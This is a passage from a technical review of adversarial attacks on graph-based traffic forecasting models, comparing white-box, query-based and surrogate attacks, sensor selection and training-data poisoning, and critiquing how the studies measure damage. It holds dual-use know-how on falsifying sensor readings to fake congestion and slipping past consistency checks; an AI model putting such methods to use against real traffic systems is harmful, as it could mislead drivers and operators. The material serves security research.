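Stand-in labels work best when the forecaster is accurate. Moving a forecast by 20 mph produces an error of at least 18 mph if the forecast was originally wrong by 2 mph, but could make it correct if it was wrong by 20 mph. On PEMS-BAY, Liu, Liu and Jiang's attack moved Graph WaveNet's forecasts by 5.16 mph on average and added 4.16 mph to the error. On METR-LA, where the model was much less accurate, the attack moved the forecasts by 2.88 mph but added only 1.59 mph to the error.

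### Choosing the sensors

Liu, Liu and Jiang let the attacker falsify 10% of the sensors, about 32 in the Bay Area. They choose these sensors in a separate first stage, where they let PGD change every sensor, but only to score them. They then calculate how sensitive the error is to each reading, average this over a batch of forecasts, discard the negative values, and combine the rest into one score per sensor. In the second stage, PGD starts again and changes only the sensors with the highest scores.

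Discarding the negative values seems questionable. A negative value marks a reading that the attacker should lower to increase the error, so the score leaves out false slowdowns. Zhang's version uses absolute values, so it counts changes in both directions.

The method also recalculates the sensors' scores at each time step, because the most sensitive ones change with the traffic. An attacker who falsifies readings from 10% of sensors at any one moment may therefore need access to many more over a day.

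This scoring added little to the damage in the main test. On PEMS-BAY, the full attack raised the error to 6.13 mph. The same attack on randomly chosen sensors raised it to 5.90 mph, which was 94% of the full attack's increase. Adapting the changes to the chosen sensors mattered more. When Liu, Liu and Jiang kept the high-scoring sensors but gave them ordinary PGD noise, the error reached only 4.60 mph. Ordinary PGD appears to have computed its changes as if every sensor would be falsified, so the changes at the chosen 10% were no longer well coordinated.

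Zhang's results also cast doubt on the value of gradient-based selection. In four tests with five falsified sensors, choosing the sensors with the most links caused the largest error three times, and choosing at random did so once. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun found that attacking the best-connected sensor did relatively little damage, but they measured the error across the network, whereas Zhang measured it at the falsified sensors themselves. A sensor whose own forecast is easy to distort may have little influence on other roads, so the two findings may not conflict.

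Other researchers have tried different selection rules. *STAA* (2023) chooses the sensors using attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input, and reports larger errors for the same attack effort. *PEANUT* (2026) attacks the graph supplied to STGCN instead of the readings, and choosing the nodes with the most links worked very well on three traffic datasets.

### What the experiments measured

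The table shows Liu, Liu and Jiang's results for whichever version of their attack, with or without momentum, did more damage. They attacked 10% of sensors and changed each reading by up to half the normalized speed range. The last two columns show the same increase in error divided by two different numbers.

| Forecaster and data | Attacker | Normal MAE, mph | Attacked MAE, mph | Increase ÷ attacked error | Increase ÷ normal error |
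|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | Grey-box | 1.975 | 6.133 | 68% | 211% |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | White-box | 2.029 | 6.471 | 69% | 219% |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | Black-box | 1.977 | 4.564 | 57% | 131% |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Grey-box | 6.350 | 7.938 | 20% | 25% |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | Grey-box | 2.832 | 10.256 | 72% | 262% |
| ASTGCN, PEMS-BAY | Grey-box | 2.358 | 5.293 | 55% | 124% |
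| MTGNN, PEMS-BAY | Grey-box | 2.150 | 16.025 | 87% | 645% |

The headline figure of 67.8% comes from the first row:

$$\frac{6.133-1.975}{6.133} = 67.8\%, \qquad \frac{6.133-1.975}{1.975} = 211\%.$$

Dividing the increase in error by the attacked error compresses large effects, because the result can never reach 100%. A doubled error becomes 50% and a tenfold error 90%. Su and colleagues divide by the normal error, which is easier to interpret. By either calculation, the headline figure understates the worst result, in which MTGNN, a forecaster that learns its own graph, had more than seven times its normal error under attack.

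On the Bay Area data, the white-box attacker does only slightly more damage than the grey-box attacker, so the lack of future values is a minor obstacle. Adversarial training on white-box attacks reduced the error under simpler PGD attacks to about 2.5 mph. The black-box attacker, using a surrogate model, still more than doubles the error.

On PEMS-BAY, the error under attack was 6.13 mph, over twice that of the historical average. The METR-LA result is harder to interpret because Graph WaveNet's error was already 6.35 mph without an attack, compared with 3.53 mph in the original tests by Wu and colleagues for forecasts one hour ahead. Liu, Liu and Jiang may have inflated the error by counting missing readings, which METR-LA stores as zeros, as real speeds. Because the model was so inaccurate before the attack, the 25% increase is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a properly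 functioning Los Angeles forecaster.

The percentage increase in error also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The headline result is for 60 minutes ahead. At five minutes, the attack raised the error from 0.95 to 3.95 mph, or by 316%. That increase is smaller in mph than the one at 60 minutes, but larger as a percentage because five-minute forecasts are normally so accurate.

Doubling the share of falsified sensors to 20% made the attack stronger. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) reports that Graph WaveNet's error rose from 1.78 to 7.82 mph on PEMS-BAY (a 339% increase) and from 22.4 to 106.2 vehicles per five minutes on PeMS-D4 (374%). Ordinary PGD on randomly chosen sensors also raised the error substantially, to 6.42 mph and 84.8 vehicles.

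Zhang attacked only five connected sensors and measured the error on their stretch of road. With a similar limit on the size of the changes, Graph WaveNet's error rose from 4.0 to 8.8 mph on METR-LA and from 1.9 to 6.1 mph on PEMS-BAY. DCRNN's error rose from 3.8 to 26.4 mph on METR-LA and from 2.0 to 29.0 mph on PEMS-BAY.

### Whether the changes are imperceptible

Liu, Liu and Jiang's limit on the perturbation allows very large changes, although they describe it as "human imperceptible". They scale speeds to a range of 0 to 1 and set the limit at 0.5. If recorded speeds run from 0 to 70 mph, that limit is 35 mph, so a sensor on a clear road could report 30 mph instead of 65. The published formulas limit the size of the change but not the resulting speed, so a true reading of 65 could also become 100, and one of 15 could become −20.

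A reading of 30 mph would be suspicious only if it clashed with neighbouring or recent readings, but speeds of 100 or −20 mph would fail a basic check. The label "imperceptible" therefore isn't justified for changes of this size, even if some would pass for ordinary congestion. In their follow-up, Liu, Zhang and Liu describe adversarial perturbations in general as "small, yet perceptible".

Another problem is that successive forecasts share readings. A forecaster that uses the past hour of data includes a reading taken at 7:30 in twelve successive forecasts. An attack optimized separately for each forecast, like the algorithm of Liu, Liu and Jiang, may require that reading to be 30 mph in one forecast and 65 mph in the next. Su and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because a reading can't be changed once the system has received it. An attacker who controls only the sensors can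 choose the newest reading but can't revise the previous eleven.

Su and colleagues tested attacks in which each reading can have only one false value, at most 10% away from the truth. They adapted PGD to this rule by choosing each reading's false value at random from those PGD had calculated for different forecasts. On data from electricity transformers, this raised the MAE of four models by 2.8% on average. Their own method, which adds up the gradients from all forecasts that share a reading, raised it by 6.7%. On road-occupancy data from PeMS, the adapted PGD attack did not make one of the models any worse. The models and the limit differ too much from those of Liu, Liu and Jiang for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that ignoring the fact that forecasts share readings can make an attack look stronger than it would be in use.

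Contradictory values are also easy to detect. Ali and colleagues compared each new input with the stored inputs from earlier periods, and this check alone caught every standard FGSM and PGD attack. They then evaded it by adding the same perturbation at every time step, so the need for consistent values makes an attack harder but not impossible.

### Why a larger error may not mean a jam

The attack of Liu, Liu and Jiang can increase the error by pushing a forecast up or down, and the noise in the stand-in labels largely determines which way each forecast moves first. The first step pushes the forecast away from its label, so the forecast moves down if the noise puts the label above it and up if the label is below. Later steps tend to continue in the same direction because moving further from the label increases the error. The attacked forecasts could therefore include both false jams and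 false free flow.

Liu, Zhang and Liu open their study with the example of a small perturbation that makes a model predict a jam where none exists. However, they report their experimental results only as the MAE and a related measure based on squared errors, which cannot confirm that the model predicted jams.

An attacker who wants the model to predict false congestion can use the same gradients with a different objective. In *A new adversarial attack method based on Shapelet applied to traffic flow*, Xu, Kang and Li (2023) used characteristic patterns from past traffic data to craft false inputs. They reported that these inputs lowered predicted speeds and produced incorrect congestion forecasts.

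Zhang gives a clearer demonstration on a short corridor. The attack alters sensor readings to minimize the difference between the forecast and an invented low speed, and it penalizes readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change too abruptly. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the alterations. In one PEMS-BAY example, the false readings fell only from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, but Graph WaveNet predicted a 31 mph jam on a road where the true speed was 68.1 mph. The attack falsified five sensors and their immediate neighbours, so the example is evidence that false congestion is possible on one stretch of freeway, not across a city.

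Making a model predict a chosen pattern across a whole city may be much harder. Ali and colleagues used PGD, with almost unlimited control over the inputs, to try to make their crowd-flow models predict two specific citywide patterns. None of the three models reproduced either pattern exactly, and the simplest model gave similar outputs for both. They attribute this to training data in which most citywide patterns look alike. For the same reason, it might be hard to make a traffic forecaster predict that every road is jammed at once if its training data rarely includes such cases, even when the attack sharply raises its average error.

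## Attacks that see only inputs and outputs

A black-box attacker has no copy of the forecaster, so they must estimate its gradients from queries or use a surrogate model. Zhu and colleagues used queries in their diffusion attack, which lowers predicted speeds across a city by falsifying a limited set of sensors.

### The objective and the budget

The attacker has to choose both the sensors and their false readings. Zhu and colleagues write this as

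$$\max_{\delta,\,z}\;\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\delta)\quad\text{with}\quad -\varepsilon^- z_i x_i \le \delta_i \le \varepsilon^+ z_i x_i,\quad \sum_i b_i z_i \le B.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the true readings of sensor $i$, and $\delta_i$ holds the changes to them. The switch $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker falsifies that sensor and 0 otherwise. The effect on the forecast for sensor $i$ is $\phi_i$, and the importance of that forecast is $w_i$. Falsifying sensor $i$ takes $b_i$ of the attacker's resources, and the total used across all sensors must not exceed $B$.

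The experiments weighted all roads equally, so a quiet road counted as much as a busy one. The effect on each road was the signed change in its forecast, and the attack made the sum of these changes as low as possible. Using the original forecast as the reference assumes that it is accurate, and Zhu and colleagues argue that there would otherwise be little reason to attack it.

The attacker could cut a reading by up to 100% or raise it by up to 50%. Where traffic moves at 60 km/h, a sensor could therefore report anything from 0 to 90 km/h, a range wide enough for the attacker to report a standstill on a clear road.

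The cost $b_i$ represents how hard a sensor is to reach. Zhu and colleagues note that city roads, for example, may have newer and better protected equipment than rural ones. In their experiments, however, they set each sensor's cost to its number of links in the road graph. That number depends on how the developers built the graph and is a weak indicator of how hard the sensor's readings are to falsify, but it strongly affects the results.

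### Estimating a gradient from two queries

An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one reading at a time and watching the forecast. With twelve readings from each of 207 detectors in Los Angeles, this would take at least 2,484 queries for a single estimate. Zhu and colleagues instead use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs only two. It moves every reading slightly up or down at random and records the total effect $\Phi$, then reverses all the moves and records the effect again. The estimate for reading $k$ is

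$$\hat g_k=\frac{\Phi(\delta+c\Delta)-\Phi(\delta-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_k},$$

where $\Delta$ is a table of random 1s and −1s and $c$ is the size of the moves.

The invented forecaster that triples the downstream reading and subtracts twice the road's own reading shows why this works. Both sensors report 100 km/h. If the attacker raises the downstream reading by 1 and lowers the road's own reading by 1, the forecast is 105. Reversing both moves gives 95. Half the difference is 5, so the estimate is 5 for the downstream reading and −5 for the road's own. If the random moves go in the same direction, the forecasts are 101 and 99, and the estimate is 1 for both readings. Each estimate is wrong, but they average to 3 and −2, the numbers by which the forecaster multiplies the two readings.

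With thousands of readings, a single estimate of one reading's effect is mostly noise because the effects of all the other readings are mixed into it. The attack takes many small steps to average out the noise, and moves any reading that goes outside the limits back within them. Zhu and colleagues ran 30,000 rounds, or 60,000 queries, to craft the final perturbation.

SPSA realistically needs private access to the forecaster, with permission to submit invented readings and receive immediate answers. Such access might exist inside a company or through a programming interface, but a public traffic map doesn't provide it. The two queries in a pair must start from the same traffic and differ only in the attacker's moves, and real traffic changes before a live service issues its next forecast. Even without that problem, 60,000 forecasts at five-minute intervals would take 208 days.

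### Choosing sensors by effect per unit of cost

Trying every combination would be impractical, since there are about 74 million ways to choose just four of the 207 sensors. The task resembles the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. A common shortcut is to pack the items with the highest ratio of value to weight first. Zhu and colleagues apply this greedy rule to sensors, with cost in place of weight.

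To estimate how valuable each sensor is as a target, the attack runs a short version of SPSA that falsifies all sensors at once, then measures how far the forecast for that sensor moves. It divides this by the sensor's cost and selects the sensors with the highest ratios until it reaches the budget. A longer SPSA run then computes false readings for the chosen sensors only.

This score is an odd measure of a sensor's value in an attack on the whole network. It measures how easily the forecast for the sensor's own road changes when every sensor's readings are false, not how much that sensor changes the forecasts for other roads. A sensor could score highly because its neighbours strongly affect it. Zhu and colleagues argue that false readings have only local effects in a model with few graph layers, so the attacker can treat well-separated sensors independently. That may justify adding up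 the effects of different sensors, but it doesn't show that a sensor has more influence when its own forecast is easier to change.

The other justification for the greedy rule is that the objective curves near zero perturbation in a way that suits greedy methods. The proof assumes that the objective is smallest at zero perturbation. This is true of the squared change in the forecast, but not of the signed change used in the experiments, which can be positive or negative. The greedy rule is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb and judged by its results.

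### Results in Los Angeles and Hong Kong

Zhu and colleagues used one week of speeds from the 207 Los Angeles detectors and a month of speeds from 179 roads in Hong Kong. They attacked STGCN, T-GCN and A3T-GCN, which all predicted speeds five minutes ahead. T-GCN combines graph convolution with a recurrent network, and A3T-GCN adds attention to that design. For the journal version, accepted in 2023, they tested the same three forecasters in four cities. The figures here come from the 2021 version.

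The table shows the average change in predicted speed across the network with a budget of 50. A node's PageRank score is higher when other well-connected nodes link to it.

| Average change, km/h | STGCN, Los Angeles | T-GCN, Los Angeles | A3T-GCN, Los Angeles | STGCN, Hong Kong | T-GCN, Hong Kong | A3T-GCN, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors with most links | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.30 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
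| Random sensors | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| Largest estimated effect | 3.18 | 1.46 | 7.66 | 18.60 | 7.43 | 28.97 |
| PageRank ÷ cost | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| Estimated effect ÷ cost | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

The full method, in the last row, had the largest effect on every model in Los Angeles. Much of its advantage seems to come from dividing each sensor's estimated effect by its cost. On T-GCN in Los Angeles, choosing sensors by estimated effect alone barely beat choosing at random, but dividing by cost tripled the attack's effect.

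The PageRank rule supports this explanation. PageRank usually rises with the number of links, but less than proportionally, so dividing it by the number of links favours sensors that have few. The rule needs the road graph but chooses sensors without queries. It still achieved about 85% of the full method's effect on STGCN and T-GCN in Los Angeles, and slightly outperformed the full method on two of the three models in Hong Kong. The query-based scores were clearly better only on A3T-GCN in Los Angeles.

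Choosing the sensors with the most links did worst, but this is weak evidence that attacking such sensors is harmless. In Los Angeles, the average sensor has 14 links, so each of the best-connected ones used at least 14 units of the attack budget, and the attacker could choose no more than three. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a sensor's position from the effect of the number of sensors attacked.

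### Whether Hong Kong is more vulnerable

A budget of 50 covers about 25 average roads in Hong Kong, or 14% of the network, but only three or four average detectors in Los Angeles, or 1.7%. The attacker can therefore falsify about eight times as large a share of the network in Hong Kong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong's forecasts may be more vulnerable because its traffic changes drastically during the day, but the difference in coverage is a simpler explanation.

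The random attack allows the fairest comparison because it doesn't favor cheap sensors. The table gives its average effect as a percentage of the original forecast. The last column shows the ratio between the two cities divided by eight, to adjust for Hong Kong's larger share of falsified roads.

| Random sensors, budget 50 | Los Angeles | Hong Kong | Ratio | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
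| STGCN | 1.65% | 28.57% | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| T-GCN | 2.51% | 16.63% | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| A3T-GCN | 3.19% | 45.33% | 14.2 | 1.8 |

Most of the gap disappears, and for T-GCN it reverses. The adjustment is rough and may somewhat overcorrect for Hong Kong. Zhu and colleagues found that larger budgets brought diminishing returns, so 25 falsified roads probably have less than 25 times the effect of one. A small real difference could remain, and the sparser road graph might explain it, since Zhang found that every attack did more damage on PeMS-D4, whose sensors have fewer redundant neighbours.

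A proper test would falsify the same share of sensors in both cities. Matching Hong Kong's 14% in Los Angeles would take a budget of about 400 at average cost, twice the largest budget Zhu and colleagues tried.

The greedy method makes the cities harder to compare because it helps the attacker much more in Los Angeles, where it had three to seven times the effect of random choice, than in Hong Kong, where it had about one and a half times the effect. Detector costs probably vary more in Los Angeles, which would give the attacker more low-cost detectors to choose from.

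### How much virtual congestion the attack created

The average speed in the Los Angeles data was 58 km/h, so a drop of 4.4 to 12.7 km/h would leave the average forecast at roughly 45 to 54 km/h. An average in that range doesn't indicate a citywide jam, though some roads may have had much larger drops. For T-GCN, the change of 4.4 km/h was smaller than the model's ordinary error of 5.6 km/h, but that error is a root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large mistakes more weight than the MAE does.

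The Los Angeles figures may be in miles per hour rather than km/h. METR-LA records speeds in mph, and 58 km/h (36 mph) would be a low average for freeways over a week that includes nights and a weekend. In that case, the drop was 7 to 20.5 km/h from an average of 93 km/h, which is the same proportion.

The average speed in Hong Kong was 45 km/h, so a drop of 12.2 to 32.9 km/h would lower the average forecast to about 12 to 33 km/h. The STGCN and A3T-GCN forecasts would look like severe congestion over much of the network. The attack also involved controlling a substantial share of the roads.

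Some of the drop comes directly from the falsified sensors. If the attacker made 25 random roads in Hong Kong report a standstill and only the forecasts for those roads fell to zero, the network average would fall by 6.3 km/h. The random attack changed the forecasts by 8.7 to 20.4 km/h, so a substantial part of the change was probably on other roads. In Los Angeles, the same calculation gives 1.0 km/h, and the random attack changed the forecasts by only 1.1 to 1.9 km/h.

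All these estimates assume that the forecast speeds fell, but the reported averages ignore direction. In one test on a version of A3T-GCN trained with random road links removed, the attack changed Hong Kong forecasts by 91.8 km/h on average. Speeds averaging 45 km/h can't fall that far without becoming negative, so the model must have predicted either negative speeds or large increases. An operator would recognize negative speeds as an error, and large increases wouldn't indicate congestion.

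### Training a surrogate model

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, Poudel and Li (2021) avoided most of the trial and error on the target model by training a surrogate. They submitted ordinary traffic data to the target, recorded its forecasts, and trained the surrogate to reproduce them. They had full access to the surrogate, so they could use its gradients to craft false inputs, which they then gave to the target.

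The data were hourly vehicle counts from 150 sensors in Los Angeles, and each model used the past twelve hours to predict the next twelve. Poudel and Li trained the surrogate on 9,157 pairs of inputs and forecasts and tested the attack on 2,616 other inputs. The surrogate for each target was a version of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. It had no road graph, so the attacker didn't need to know how the target linked its sensors.

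This approach seems more practical than SPSA against a live service. If a forecaster used public sensor readings and published its forecasts, the attacker could collect the training pairs by recording both. At one forecast every five minutes, collecting 9,157 pairs would take about a month. The target's inputs would have to match the public readings closely, which is unlikely for a navigation company that relies on private location data from phones.

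The attack also assumes more control over the sensors than the diffusion attack does. Poudel and Li set no limit on the number of falsified sensors, so all 150 could report false values. Each value could change by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, but no count could fall below zero.

The attacks targeted DCRNN, linear regression, a historical average, and GCGRNN, a recurrent forecaster that learns its own adjacency matrix. The table shows the RMSE, in vehicles per hour, for FGSM and for a version that takes several smaller steps. The last column is an estimate of the error FGSM added.

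| Target | No attack | FGSM | Several steps | Rise under FGSM | Added error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 530 | 670 | 607 | 26.4% | 410 |
| DCRNN | 770 | 1,186 | 1,014 | 54.1% | 903 |
| Linear regression | 1,870 | 1,917 | 1,891 | 2.5% | 419 |
| Historical average | 935 | 935 | 935 | 0% | 0 |

The added error is larger than the simple difference between the columns because RMSE averages the squares of the errors. If the attack's error is unrelated to the original error, the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

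$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{attacked}}^2=\text{RMSE}_{\text{normal}}^2+\text{added error}^2.$$

By this estimate, the attack disturbed linear regression as much as it disturbed GCGRNN. Linear regression's error rose by a small percentage only because its forecasts were already poor. Poudel and Li noticed the same thing when they measured how far the predictions moved, and suggested that low accuracy might contribute to the apparent robustness of the simpler models. The 2.5% rise is therefore not a reason to choose linear regression, whose error without an attack was higher than DCRNN's error under attack.

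The historical average is immune to this attack because it ignores current readings. Under FGSM, GCGRNN still had a smaller error than the historical average, while DCRNN had a larger one. An operator who detected the attack would therefore have improved accuracy by switching from DCRNN to the historical average, but reduced it by switching from GCGRNN.

The single-step FGSM also did more harm than the multi-step attack, although multi-step attacks usually work better against a known model. Poudel and Li found that the multi-step attack changed the inputs much less overall, so the result doesn't show that single-step attacks transfer better.

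The experiment used flow data and increased the error in either direction, so it can't show whether the models predicted jams. Its hourly forecasts, up to twelve hours ahead, would also matter more for planning than for choosing a route now. Liu, Liu and Jiang tested speed forecasts, which are closer to those drivers might use, and found that a surrogate attack more than doubled Graph WaveNet's error.

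### Why an attack on one model works on another

A false input crafted on one model can fool another if the two respond to changes in a similar way. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a formal definition of transfer and an upper bound on its success. For a small perturbation of total size $\varepsilon$, the idea is

$$\text{increase in error}\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|.$$

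Here $\|g\|$ is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is, and $\theta$ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. The surrogate attack does as much harm as an attack with full knowledge of the target if the two gradients point in the same direction, and almost none if they are at right angles.

The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the target's forecast changes by 3 for each unit of the downstream reading and by −2 for each unit of the road's own reading, while the surrogate has learned 2 and −1. Both numbers are wrong, but $\cos\theta$ is 0.99, so the attack loses only 1% of its effect. If the surrogate had learned 1 and 1, $\cos\theta$ would be 0.20 and the attack would lose 80% of its effect.

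Poudel and Li attribute the large effect on DCRNN to a surrogate that closely resembled it. According to the formula, the effect could also be large because DCRNN has larger gradients, which would make it react strongly even to attacks built on a mediocre surrogate. Zhang's results favour this second explanation, since DCRNN was also the most vulnerable of the five models in those tests. Measuring the angle between the surrogate's gradients and DCRNN's would show which explanation is right.

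Surrogates also tend to work better when their complexity matches the target's, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can craft the false data against several different surrogates at once, which favours changes that fool all of them.

### False readings built from traffic patterns

An attacker can also start from shapes that occur in real traffic. Xu and colleagues built their false congestion from shapelets, short stretches of a data series that help distinguish one kind of series from another. In traffic, a shapelet might be the steep fall in speed as a jam begins. The researchers tested the false inputs on a graph-based forecaster using two real datasets.

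Readings built this way might look more natural than readings in which every number is changed separately. But even a realistic drop in speed can be inconsistent with the readings from sensors on either side.

### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning can harm even the historical average, which false live readings do not affect. If it predicts Monday's traffic by averaging the past four Mondays, removing 400 vehicles an hour from one Monday's records lowers the forecast by 100 vehicles an hour on each of the next four Mondays.

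In *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a straight line fitted to two data points. The attacker may move one point a limited distance and wants to flatten the line. To use invented numbers, suppose traffic moves at 60 mph when a road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and at 40 mph when it carries 2,000. The fitted line predicts 30 mph at 2,500 vehicles an hour. If the attacker changes the 40 to 50, the line flattens and the prediction rises to 45 mph, which hides congestion. Changing the 40 to 30 instead steepens the line and lowers the prediction to 15 mph, which exaggerates congestion.

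For a larger model, the attacker has to solve one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_{x}\;\|S(x)-S(\bar x)\|\quad\text{with}\quad\|x-\bar x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the true training data, $x$ is the falsified version, and $S(x)$ is the model that results from training on $x$. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model. To evaluate a set of false data exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it, whereas an attack on a deployed model only requires running a trained model.

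The formula above rewards any change in the model, whether or not it leads to false congestion. In *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose a faulty model and search for small changes to the data that would produce it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges to any model that training on permitted data could produce. An attacker who wanted false congestion could in principle choose a model that predicts jams too readily.

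The main technical problem is that ordinary gradients may not exist. Transport models often include fixed limits, such as the shortest and longest green time at a traffic signal. Near a limit, the trained model may respond differently when a data point rises than when it falls. In the paper's example, the attacker wants to increase $x+2|x|$, starting from $x=0$. The total increases at a rate of 3 if $x$ moves up and at a rate of 1 if it moves down. There is no single gradient at zero, so the method calculates the rate in each direction and chooses the direction with the faster increase.

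The poisoning test used a model that detects lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The attacker knew the model and all of its training data. This setup is very different from attacking a neural network that forecasts speeds for hundreds of roads, so the test provides little evidence about whether poisoning could create false congestion across a city.

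An attacker without that knowledge would have to rely on transfer. As *Wild Patterns Reloaded* explains, they could collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, craft poisoned records against the surrogate, and hope that those records also harm the real model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tested this for poisoning that degrades most of a model's predictions, but with classifiers rather than traffic forecasters.

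Four of the researchers who ran the lane-change test also wrote *Transferability in data poisoning attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models* (2024). Wang and colleagues group it with the attacks of Liu, Liu and Jiang and of Zhu and colleagues as examples of "poisoning" a small subset of traffic data. The latter two attack models already in use, so "poisoning" here doesn't necessarily mean corrupting training data. Transfer needs to be tested separately for training-data poisoning and for attacks on models in use, because poisoned records can affect a forecast only if their effect persists through the target's own training.

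An attacker's access to similar data would also differ between systems. California publishes its detector records, so someone attacking a forecaster trained on them could train a surrogate on the same records. It would be much harder to get data similar to a navigation company's private phone records.

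## What network-wide error shows and what it hides

Most experiments with untargeted attacks report the damage as an average error over the whole network. This average doesn't show whether the attack moved the forecast towards congestion, whether the errors fall on busy roads, or whether anyone would act on the wrong predictions.

### Equal errors with opposite meanings

Suppose a network has two clear roads, where traffic moves at 60 mph, and two jammed roads, where it moves at 20 mph. Without an attack, the forecast is exactly right. A road counts as congested when its speed falls below 60% of its normal night-time speed, the threshold used in *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026). Here that means below 36 mph. The table compares three hypothetical attacks.

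| | Forecast, clear roads | Forecast, jammed roads | MAE, mph | Average signed error, mph | Roads forecast as congested | Minutes to drive one mile on each of the four roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Attack A | 30 | 20 | 15 | −15 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Attack B | 60 | 50 | 15 | +15 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Attack C | 45 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 6.1 |

Attack A makes the model predict congestion on both clear roads, while attack B hides both real jams. Attack C makes every forecast wrong but leaves each road on the same side of the threshold. The MAE is 15 mph in all three cases. The signed error distinguishes A from B, but it is zero for C because the errors cancel.

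A 10 mph error also counts the same in the MAE at any speed, but it changes the predicted travel time much more when traffic is slow. Forecasting 50 mph on a road that moves at 60 adds 12 seconds to the predicted time for each mile, while forecasting 10 mph on a road that moves at 20 adds three minutes.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun measured errors as a percentage of the true speed, which gives slow roads more weight. But percentages can also mislead. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) reports an average error of 9.67% over all its tests and only 6.45% while an incident was blocking a road. The forecasts were no more accurate in seconds during incidents, but trips took longer, so the same error was a smaller share of the trip.

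### Busy roads and changed decisions

A sensor on a freeway that carries 6,000 vehicles an hour counts as much towards the MAE as one on a road that carries 300. An error of 20 mph on the freeway would mislead up to twenty times as many drivers. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* avoids this by combining the forecasts into a single travel-time index that weights each road by its daily traffic and length. The models ranked differently on this index than on their errors for individual roads, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total. Attacks could also rank differently on such an index for the same reason.

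Even a large error on a busy road may have no effect if it doesn't change anyone's decision. Mo Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The better route changes only when the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses the fixed cost. In this example, a prediction line that fits the data well gives the wrong switching point, while one that fits much worse gives the right one.

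Mo Liu measures the harm as a decision loss, which for a driver is

$$\text{loss} = \text{true time on the route chosen from the forecast} - \text{true time on the fastest route}.$$

Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes on the freeway and 25 on the alternative. If an attack raises the freeway forecast to 24 minutes, the driver still takes the freeway and loses no time. If it raises the forecast to 26 minutes, the driver switches and loses five minutes. An attacker who maximizes the MAE would prefer a forecast of 60 minutes, which has nearly seven times the error of the 26-minute forecast, but the driver would still lose only five minutes.

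### Errors at the moments that matter

The error is also averaged over time, and traffic hardly changes most of the time, so a low average can hide large errors during sudden changes. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues, 2025) compares two artificial forecasts for PEMS-BAY. It defines a sudden event as a change in speed of at least 20 mph within the past hour, and counts a forecast as correct if it comes within 10 mph of the true speed. The first forecast missed every sudden event but was perfect otherwise, and had an MAE of 0.09 mph. The second caught every sudden event but had small random errors everywhere, which gave it an MAE of 1.53 mph.

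Only about 0.3% of the data points were sudden events, so an attack that added a 30 mph error at just those points would raise the MAE by about 0.1 mph. Links between sensors also matter most at these points. When Kralj and colleagues compared a forecaster with graph links to one without, the errors one hour ahead differed by 0.33 mph on average, but by 2.44 mph at sudden events.

A low average error can hide poor forecasts at the times when drivers and operators most need good ones. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose forecasting models, without any attack, on sensors that often record congestion. On PEMS-BAY, the error one hour ahead was about 3 mph overall and just over 1 mph in free flow, but about 11 mph when traffic was between free flow and congestion or changing from one to the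 other.

### Zhang's objections to untargeted tests

Zhang argues that untargeted tests assume an attacker with too many sensors, too much knowledge and no plausible purpose. Some tests assume the attacker can falsify 20% of a city's sensors, which would require physical or network access to each of those sensors. A real attacker would probably not have the model either, and might see live readings from only part of the network. Zhang expects a real attacker to have a local aim, such as inflating the predicted travel time on a rival's corridor, clearing a route, or diverting traffic past a chosen place. Success on one corridor would be hard to see in an error averaged over the whole network.

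The objection about the number of sensors doesn't apply to every study. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun falsified one sensor, and the diffusion attack of Zhu and colleagues could alter only three or four average detectors in Los Angeles at its standard budget. Both studies still gave the attacker unusual access, the first to the model itself and the second through tens of thousands of queries.

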